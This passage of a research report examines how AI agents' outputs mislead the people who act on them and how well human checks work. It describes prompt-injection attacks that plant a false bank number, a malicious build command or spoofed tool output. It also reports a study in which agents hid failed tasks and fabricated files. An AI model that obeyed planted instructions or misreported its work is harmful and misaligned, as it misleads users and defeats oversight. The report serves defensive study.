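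In the bank-details case, Copilot's answer still listed the original files as its sources, according to Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024). Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* describes such references as a way for users to see where an answer came from, and shows that attackers can manipulate them. In this case the attacker didn't need to change them. Someone who opened the genuine file could have found the right number, but the list of sources makes that seem unnecessary. In a similar test, described in Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection*, the imagined user asks Copilot for a company's bank details to avoid looking them up in an Excel file.

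The demonstration ended with Copilot's answer. In a real fraud, the victim would copy the number into the bank's payment form and authorise the transfer, and the supplier would go unpaid. Criminals have long emailed companies false notices that a supplier has changed banks, and a careful finance department phones the supplier to confirm. Copilot's answer might not prompt that call, because it mentions no change and looks like a record the company already holds.

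As of 11 August 2024, none of the ten security mechanisms Zenity found in Copilot stopped the attack. Microsoft has since deployed protections against prompt injection, so the demonstration should not be taken to describe Copilot today. But the underlying weakness has persisted. In a demonstration reported by SecurityWeek, Zenity got Google's Gemini to give the attacker's bank account when the user asked for a particular customer's. Vendors had patched the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws that Zenity presented alongside it, but marked the others "won't fix". *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the security company Permiso showed that text in an email could still manipulate Copilot's summaries. These were all researchers' demonstrations, and none involved a victim who made a payment.

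Businesses already plant instructions in AI assistants for their own benefit. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicked the button, the prompt instructed their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant later helps an employee draft a purchasing recommendation, it may favour that company, and the employee who signs the document won't know why.

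### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings provide the largest public record of people submitting AI output without checking it. Someone asks a model for a legal argument, the model makes up a precedent without any outside tampering, and the person files it under their own name. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects the resulting court decisions in a database.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered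 them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

The judge attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal research services, imported the fake opinion's full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Both removed the text within days, but until then a lawyer who looked up the citation could have found what appeared to be a real case. Similarly, once somebody registers an invented package name, a developer who looks it up can find a package that exists.

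Opponents and courts bear much of the harm. In a January ruling quoted in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the New York judge Linda Kevins said that such errors waste the other side's time and money, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on fake opinions. In England, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

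The same article describes a draft that did harm without a fake citation. A police officer gave Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it for a victim personal statement, which tells a court how a crime has affected someone. The officer asked for a text that would make a judge weep and secure the highest possible sentence. Copilot wrote the draft to move the court, in the name of someone who had not written it. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The police removed the officer from frontline duty.

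Correcting a draft does not always remove the error. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants pointed out fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a new version the next day. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

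### What the number of court cases can show

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. The database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so an accusation from the other side is not enough.

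The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models. The figures for the latest quarters may rise as he finds more decisions. The year's total is still high. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker on which 1,264 of 2,203 cases came from 2026.

Nobody knows how many court filings people have drafted with AI, so these figures can't be converted into a rate. The 2,334 cases could mean that one AI-assisted filing in a hundred contains fabricated material, or one in a hundred thousand. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered". He may well be right given how much litigation there is, but his database can't show whether he is.

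The count also misses errors that nobody noticed and errors that a court noticed but did not write about, as UNC Law Library points out. The library gives three American totals from early June 2026: 1,058 cases in Charlotin's database, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. The highest is a third above the lowest. British totals depend even more on the definition. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in published judgments in England and Wales, while the tracker described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 by October, including suspected cases and cases from earlier years.

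About 60 per cent of the American cases involved people representing themselves and 40 per cent involved lawyers, by UNC Law Library's reading of Charlotin's data. Hicks (2026) also reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that people without lawyers account for most cases worldwide. They often can't afford the commercial databases and may not know that a model can invent a case. Better access to case law would help them more than it would help lawyers, who generally could have checked the invented citations they filed. Some lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time.

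Research papers allow a better measurement because an auditor can check every paper's references without waiting for a complaint. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the errors.

For legal drafts, the nearest equivalent is an experiment on the models themselves. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked the more than 8,000 citations that resulted. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 per cent of their citations and the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, invented 1.23 per cent, but the share rose again to 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a draft with ten citations would contain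 at least one invented citation about 12 per cent of the time at the lowest rate and 49 per cent at GPT-5.1's. The experiment included no models released after late 2025, so it does not contradict Charlotin's explanation for the fall in 2026.

These percentages cover only citations that point to no real case or to a different one. A real case that does not support the argument is harder to catch, because a search for its name will find it. The researchers also inserted errors into excerpts from genuine briefs to test whether AI could find them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4 per cent of the errors overall but only 52.8 per cent of the wrong page references. It scored 55 per cent on a measure that also penalises false alarms, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. A lawyer who used it would still have to look up many correct citations.

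Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and California and Texas have proposed similar rules. Signing a filing then certifies that someone has checked the citations, but it doesn't make them easier to check.

### Spreadsheets and configuration files

Some files, unlike a brief, take effect when a program opens them, before anyone reads them. Spreadsheet programs treat a cell as a formula if its text begins with certain characters, such as an equals sign. Attackers exploited this long before AI agents existed, using a technique called formula injection. Suppose an agent collects responses from a public web form into a spreadsheet, and an attacker has entered a formula as a company name. The agent copies the response accurately. When an employee opens the file, the program calculates the formula and shows the result, which might look like an ordinary name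 or link.

Depending on the program and its settings, such a formula can put a false figure into a total or create a link that sends the contents of nearby cells to the attacker when someone clicks it. Spreadsheet programs often warn before they load outside data, but an employee who got the file from their own agent has little reason to take the warning seriously. Ordinary mistakes can also do harm. If an agent's formula for a budget total leaves out the last row, the employee sees a plausible number and may submit it without looking at the formula.

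Configuration files are more dangerous because many contain commands that run whenever a developer builds or opens a project. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that starts with a malicious setup guide published online. When a developer asks a coding agent to configure a project, the agent finds the guide and writes the attacker's command into a configuration file. The edit looks harmless because the developer asked for a change to that file. The command then runs in the background every time the developer builds the project, and if the developer shares the file, it can also run on colleagues' machines.

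The researchers assumed that the attack's target was a careful developer who watches what the agent does and would refuse an obviously destructive command. Even this developer has only one good chance to notice the problem, when the agent edits the file, because people rarely look at a working setup's configuration again unless something breaks. In laboratory tests, the researchers planted their command through all nine combinations of agent and code editor they tried, and could run any command with every agent except Cursor. More than half of the developers in their user study left configuration tasks to agents.

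Code that a person merges into a shared project carries a similar risk. Choi and colleagues submitted a malicious code change containing text that imitated the output of one of an AI agent's tools. The agent took the text as genuine and merged the change without reviewing the code. If a person makes the final decision instead, they may see only the agent's report that the code is fine, as the finance operator saw only a statement that the payment was safe.

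### Results and files that the agent makes up

An agent may also hand over a file or result it has invented. The misleading answers after the database deletion at Replit were one incident, but Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, measured how often agents hide failure. They ran agents based on 11 models through 200 tasks in which something ordinary went wrong, such as a broken tool or a missing file. No attacker was involved, and nobody told the agents to lie.

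The researchers call the behaviour "upward deception", by analogy with employees who mislead their bosses. Under their definition, a case counts as deception if the agent's final report makes the task look successful but the record of what it did shows that the task failed. The agent need not have intended to mislead anyone.

| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average across 11 models (range) | What the user would rely on |
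| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent could not open the file | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% (27.5–97.5%) | A guess presented as a finding from the file |
| The file lacked the needed information | Answered without saying so | 76% (55–90%) | A figure that the file does not contain |
| The agent could not open the right file, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 54% (2.5–90%) | Figures from the wrong document |
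| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | Did not report the failed download | 72% (30–97.5%) | A task that looks complete |
| The same | Made up the file and saved it | 22% (5–42.5%) | An invented document under the requested name |
| The file did not exist online | Did not report this | About 60% (0–82.5%) | Analysis of a document that does not exist |
| The same | Made up the file and saved it | 45% (0–70%) | An invented document under the requested name |

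In one case, an agent searched for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto and recorded that it had found none. It then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. A clinician who copied that number into a patient's record would have no sign that the search had failed. Other agents wrote whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the file names the user had requested, and analysed them as if they had downloaded them.

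A user who doubts the agent's summary might reasonably check it against the source file, but these invented files will agree with the summary because the same agent wrote both. The user would have to look for the original independently, and in some of these tasks no original existed.

The percentages describe what agents do after a failure, not how often failures occur in everyday work. GPT-5 judged the answers, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers leniently counted an agent that made up a file as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 itself scored zero on the tasks with a nonexistent file, partly because it labelled the files it made up. Although OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception, it failed to report an unreadable file in 62.5 per cent of the simpler tasks.

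Strict answer formats made agents more likely to leave failures unreported. Many tasks required the agent to choose from a list or reply in a fixed structure. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. A required form field creates the same problem, because the agent has nowhere to write that it could not find the value. Telling the three models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the rates only fell from between 64 and 83 per cent to between 25 and 50 per cent. Someone designing a form for an agent could add a "not found" option to every field, although the study did not test this.

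## Estimating how often people check before they act

In most of these cases, the person could have prevented the harm by checking. How much this protects people depends on how often they check and how often a check finds the problem. There are no good field data on this for handoff artifacts. The best numbers come from experiments and from one company's product records. Some count people who noticed something odd, some count people who kept a right answer when the machine gave a wrong one, and others count refusals to approve an action. These rates are not interchangeable, because someone can notice a problem and go ahead anyway, or refuse for an unrelated reason.

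### Automation bias before language models

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. People without the computer did better than people whose computer was very reliable but not perfect.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half also had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

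The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average (errors of commission), although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but doubting the aid in general often did not lead students to check a particular instruction. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agent could likewise make its users more accurate on average but worse at catching its mistakes.

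In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reduce errors. Neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second crew member, although the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Only explaining automation bias and how to avoid it helped, cutting errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no effect on errors of omission. These results give little support to the notice under many chatbots' answers that tells users to check important information.

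Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since the students who learned about the bias still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Most people who use an agent are in this position, since they often delegate a task so they can do something else.

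Experience makes people somewhat less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. This shows that an expert's skill at a task does not fully carry over to checking a machine that does it. The figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because a real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would probably lose its users' trust.

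Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because people miss what an aid misses for several different reasons, and training addresses only some of them. A person may be inattentive, may have learned from long experience that checking rarely finds anything, or may lack the information to check, and a reminder helps only with inattention.

### What people noticed when an agent deceived them

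*Are You Sure?* is the most direct test of agent-mediated deception so far. The researchers recruited 303 people online. Most used AI daily or frequently, and about two in five worked in IT or technical jobs. Each person completed three of nine tasks with an agent in a simulated workplace, without knowing that the experiment was about security.

| Task | What the researchers planted or changed | What happened |
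| --- | --- | --- |
| Write cover letters | Invisible text in a job advertisement | A letter contained a foreign spelling of "University" |
| Choose the best job candidate | An invisible layer in one CV | The agent's ranking favoured that candidate |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | The report gave a falsely high risk score |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misleading text in the code's comments | The assessment was flawed |
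| Answer a question with sources | Hidden text on the top search result | The answer had invented citations |
| Find a software package | A false guide in the agent's knowledge base | The agent recommended a malicious package with a name like a real one |
| Book a health appointment, then a flight | Poor separation between the two tasks | The flight booking included private health information |
| Review and answer emails | An email with instructions for the agent | The agent sent out personal data and deleted the evidence |
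| Choose a taxi service | A false description of one of the agent's tools | The price comparison added $10 to a competitor's fare |

In the email task, unlike the cases in the previous two sections, the agent caused the harm itself. Most of those cases ended with something for the person to use, such as a letter, a ranking or the name of a package.

Each participant got one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a single notice about possible risks at the start. Others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every answer. The rest got a dialog box that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output and stayed open until they acknowledged it. After the tasks, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing.

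Participants noticed something odd in 8.6 per cent of cases with the static notice, 20.0 per cent with the persistent reminder and 25.0 per cent with the interrupting alert. Only 2.7 per cent with the static notice could describe what the attack had done. The figure for the alert appears to be 17.2 per cent, although the paper labels that pair of numbers inconsistently. Only 24 per cent of those who had the static notice recalled seeing it. The result for the alert is more discouraging, because the alert interrupted people at the suspicious output and they still reported nothing odd in 75 per cent of cases.

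The paper describes the 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but its numbers fit a share of completed tasks. Its tables list 183 people in the static-notice group, and 47 of their 549 tasks would give that rate. The paper also reports that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, noticed an attack. The task rate is more useful to a designer, because each artifact needs its own check.

#### Experts, easy checks and misplaced trust

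In the software package task, none of the IT professionals who had the static notice found anything odd about the malicious package, compared with 8.1 per cent of the other participants. The researchers attribute this to an "expert's paradox", in which skilled people judge the quality of the agent's work but assume its process is honest. The numbers are too small to support this claim. The percentages for the two coding tasks fit groups of 22 professionals and 37 others, so probably three people noticed the package, none of them professionals. If expertise made no difference, that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Across all tasks with the static notice, professionals noticed 6.8 per cent of attacks and the others 9.6 per cent, a difference that could also be due to chance. The results do support the weaker claim that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

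The alert helped most when participants could check the output easily. The share who noticed the problem rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent for the cover letters and from 9.8 to 50 per cent for the web search, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for the taxi comparison and from 9.3 to 15 per cent for the emails. The researchers explain that someone can quickly recheck a letter or a search result, but checking a fare or the authenticity of an email takes more work. This is plausible, although each percentage with the alert is based on about 20 people, so the 50 per cent for the web search is about ten people. Some problems were also easier to see than others, since a misspelled word is more noticeable than a fare that is $10 too high.

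Many participants who missed the attack said they trusted AI more after the experiment than before, and the increase tended to be larger among those who had seen the reminder or the alert. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants took the warning as a sign that the system was well protected, when it was meant to make them doubt a particular answer. In the alert group, people who missed the attacks also rated the experience as more pleasant than people who noticed them (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore have little reason to suspect that its warnings were failing.

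People's own accounts of how often they check also did not predict how many attacks they noticed. Before the experiment, 75.9 per cent of participants said that they often or always double-checked AI output. With the static notice, these participants noticed 8.26 per cent of attacks, and the rest noticed 8.22 per cent. Some of the checking was shallow. One student reported checking "the first few things" and trusting the rest if those matched, which can miss a wrong account number further down a long form.

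Participants who trusted the agent's answer less during a task noticed 23.2 per cent of attacks, compared with 7.0 per cent for those who trusted it more. The researchers treat low trust as a cause of noticing, but they asked about trust after participants had seen the output, so spotting a strange result could have lowered their trust instead.

#### How far to rely on the 8.6 per cent

The experiment measured whether participants noticed something odd, not what they would have done next. A participant who answered "Unsure" might still have installed the package, so the rate of stopping could be lower than the rate of noticing. It could also be higher, because a developer may abandon a package for reasons unrelated to security. The tasks were simulated, so participants had nothing to lose. The researchers also asked about oddities only after the tasks, when participants may have forgotten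 a passing doubt.

The paper also reports its group sizes inconsistently. The methods section describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables give 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages match the tables. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce a split this uneven, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the warning they saw. The gap between 8.6 and 25.0 per cent is large enough that interruption probably did help, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

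### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical experiments have an advantage over asking people what they noticed, because researchers can compare a doctor's decision with a known right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

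Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the scores average all six cases, and the correct advice helped both groups equally, the loss on the three affected cases would be about 28 points. Some physicians never saw the errors, since only about 70 per cent consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The course did not make the physicians safe from bad advice, though it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

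Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied doctors who could inspect the evidence behind an AI system's answers. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported that answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer 64.3 per cent of the time.

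In 48 decisions, the physicians were right at first and the system was wrong. When they judged that none of the sources supported the system's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. They had checked the sources, as a cautious user should, but the sources seemed to confirm the mistake. The sample is small, and the sources may not explain the whole difference, because physicians already inclined to accept the answer may have judged its sources generously. Still, the result suggests that the real files Copilot listed beside a false account number could mislead even people who check them.

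The error rate in these data also depends heavily on which decisions are included. The physicians replaced a right answer with the system's wrong one 17 times. That is 2 per cent of all 736 decisions, but 35 per cent of the decisions in which they could have made this mistake.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a low rate of the first type. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice, and abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right, so this does not mean that experts resisted 93 per cent of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often these reversals happened, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

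Oversight can work well when the reviewer knows the subject and can consult the original record. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI model from Google. They usually caught these when they used the model's advice, and they made fewer errors overall with its help. They often described the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about one. The 6.5 per cent comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it would not include any hallucinations they missed.

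### Programmers and permission prompts

Experiments with early coding assistants, which were much weaker than today's, gave mixed results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C, and found that an assistant increased the rate of critical security bugs by no more than about 10 per cent. Both experiments measured the finished code, so they do not show whether a programmer never read a suggestion or read it and missed the flaw.

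More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. In August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic calls this habituation to permission prompts "approval fatigue".

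The 97 per cent approval rate mostly reflects how often the agent proposes something acceptable, so it does not prove that users have stopped paying attention. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 per cent, while someone who approves everything without reading would approve 100 per cent. Real users approve less than either, so they must refuse many harmless commands, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task.

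Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, an early version wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore approved a larger share of ordinary actions than users do, even though it evaluated each one. A high approval rate is therefore not enough by itself to show that users aren't checking.

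Skipping the check is not always careless. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and one in a thousand is dangerous, a developer spends almost three hours reading for each dangerous command found. That time is well spent if the command could delete a production database, but not if the likely damage is a lost scratch file that takes a minute to restore. The developer may also fail to count harm to customers or colleagues, as the employee at Meta presumably did not consider the exposure of other people's data.

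When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. A plan is easier to understand than a single command and comes at a natural point to stop and think. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure is evidence that they engage with plans, but not that they are good at spotting danger.

The approval rate also omits the most permissive users, who see few prompts or none. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks turned off. Sixty-two per cent of users have at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

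#### A test with a dangerous command

A better way to measure checking is to give people something dangerous to approve and count how many refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through the session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Nothing dangerous ran when the others approved it.

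This experiment fills the main gap in *Are You Sure?* by measuring what people do, and the results are similarly poor. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

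The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer would be at work. But the command was clearly dangerous, while a real attacker would try to make it look routine. Anthropic also published the test to support a product decision. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved, and missed six that testers refused. That leaves 110 commands that got past both, so a user who kept the prompts and added auto mode's classifier would still have let about one in ten through.

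Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode suggests that the classifier does better, but users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work. Because all these sessions had been flagged, neither percentage is a rate for everyday use.

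The classifier reviews only actions the agent is about to take, so it doesn't protect a person who copies a command from the agent's answer into another terminal.

### A worked estimate from exposure to harm

A designer can combine these rates step by step to estimate what share of an agent's outputs are both harmful and acted on. The example below covers attacks made through planted content. Only one of its rates comes from an experiment, and the others are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

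| Step | Rate | Basis | Outputs remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent produces outputs | – | Assumption | 1,000,000 |
| The agent reads planted content | 1 in 10,000 | Assumption | 100 |
| The planted content alters the output | 10% | Assumption | 10 |
| The person does not notice | 91.4% | 8.6% noticed with a static notice in *Are You Sure?* | 9.14 |
| The person acts on it | 30% | Assumption | 2.74 |

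The expected number of harms is therefore about 2.7 per million outputs. The calculation makes the optimistic assumption that nobody who notices a problem goes on to act. It also assumes that every altered output does harm if someone acts on it.

If the designer replaces the static notice with an interrupting alert and the noticing rate rises to 25 per cent, the number of harms falls by 18 per cent, to about 2.3. If better filtering instead cuts the share of exposed outputs that the attack alters from 10 to 5 per cent, the number falls to about 1.4. Doing both reduces it to about 1.1.

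The alert achieves less because most people still miss the attack. It almost triples the share who notice, but the estimate multiplies by the share who do not, which falls only from 91.4 to 75 per cent. To halve the harm through noticing alone, about 54 per cent of people would have to notice, slightly above the best result for any single task that the researchers highlighted. A check that 90 per cent of people passed would cut the number to 0.3, far below what halving the altered share achieves. The alert's weak result is therefore a reason to make checks much easier rather than give up on them.

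The assumptions affect the estimate more than either improvement does. If the agent encountered planted content while producing one output in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the starting figure would be 27 harms. The 30 per cent is also a guess. If people acted on altered outputs as often as Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, they would act on 86.4 per cent of the ten, resulting in 8.6 harms. A team can measure these two rates for its own agent, the first by sampling what the agent reads and the second by planting harmless test cases.

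Attacks can also come in clusters, which an average of 2.7 doesn't show. A single planted page on a popular subject can reach hundreds of users in a week, and all of them may receive the same false phone number. A company might therefore see no harm for months and then dozens of cases at once. The harms also differ in size, so a designer might accept several broken test files but not one payment to a thief.

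Ordinary mistakes need a separate calculation because they do not depend on planted content. If one output in 1,000 contained a harmful error, and people noticed and acted at the same rates, a million outputs would lead to about 274 harms. Better filtering of planted content would not change that number, but it would fall to 225 if people noticed 25 per cent of the errors.

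## Showing the person what will actually happen

People caught more attacks when they could easily check the agent's output, and reading an accurate description of what is about to happen is one of the easiest checks. Consent integrity means that what happens is exactly what the person approved, so it depends on such a description. It is simplest to achieve while the agent's own software still controls the action, as with an approval prompt. It can still be partly achieved when the person runs a command or opens a link somewhere else.

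### From digital signatures to agents

The idea comes from digital signatures, where engineers call it "what you see is what you sign". A signature covers the bits of a file, but the signer sees only a program's rendering of them. *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues) therefore calls the slogan "intrinsically wrong" and proposes a weaker requirement, that the signer and anyone who later verifies the signature see presentations with the same meaning. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan) examines documents whose visible contents can change while the signature stays valid. For example, a contract that recalculates its price each time it opens could show the signer one figure and a court another.

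Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, apply the same idea to payments. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing overview*, the wallet's own screen shows what a transaction does, who receives what, and how much. Trezor, another manufacturer, promises that its wallets' screens are accurate whatever the computer shows. If the wallet can't decode the transaction, however, the owner sees unreadable data and has to approve it without knowing what it does.

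*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) reports that blind signing has contributed to billions in losses, including the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. As a remedy, it announces a public registry of readable descriptions for transactions on the Ethereum network. Anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers check it, and each wallet decides which sources to trust.

European payment law has a similar rule, called dynamic linking. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the code authorising the payment be specific to both. If someone changes the payee afterwards, the code no longer works. The European Banking Authority notes that the law does not prescribe a technical method.

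*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies the principle to AI agents and calls it consent integrity. It has four conditions. Software outside the agent must generate the description of the action from the action itself. The description must include the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the action will delete. The agent must not be able to alter or answer the approval screen. The approval must apply only to that action.

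Showing people what will actually happen is harder with an agent than with a hardware wallet. The wallet's trusted screen is separate from the computer that might be compromised, but an agent usually writes its own approval requests. A payment also has an obvious payee and amount, whereas an agent's action may be a line of code that even an expert has to decode.

### Why the agent's own description is no evidence

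Security researchers have shown that attackers can falsify the approval dialogs of AI agents, as Weng recounts.

A description is evidence of what an action will do only if a different action would have been described differently. A compromised agent can write "Save draft" whether the button saves a draft or sends money. If one request in a thousand is malicious and the wording is the same either way, the chance of an attack is still one in a thousand after the person reads it. Text copied from a web page has the same problem, because whoever built the page chose the button's label.

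*Approve What, Exactly?* reports an extreme case from a test of a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool asked for approval of two payments, 10 to one account and 10,000 to another. The two requests were byte-for-byte identical, and both payments went through once the test program accepted the requests.

The researchers also gave 23 attacks to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. The models refused 30 per cent of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98 per cent when they saw a card built from the real action. In one attack, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss, as instructed, and sent a blind copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved this when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. The models caught 96 per cent of look-alike web addresses from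 the agent's description, but only because it repeated the suspicious address.

The agent's account can still help a person understand the purpose of an action, so the card in *Approve What, Exactly?* includes it in a box that is closed by default and labelled as untrusted.

### The Verifiable Action Card

*The Verifiable Action Card* applies the principle to an agentic browser, in which an agent clicks and types for the user. On one of its test pages, the user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labelled "Save draft", but hidden fields in the form specify a transfer of 5,000 to an attacker's account. When the agent clicks the button, an ordinary dialog copies the label and asks the user to approve "Save draft". The user approves, and the money goes to the attacker.

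The card design has five components. The first is origin marking, in which the browser labels everything from the page as untrusted data to help the model distinguish it from the user's instruction. A model may still follow planted text, so the design does not rely on these labels to stop an attack.

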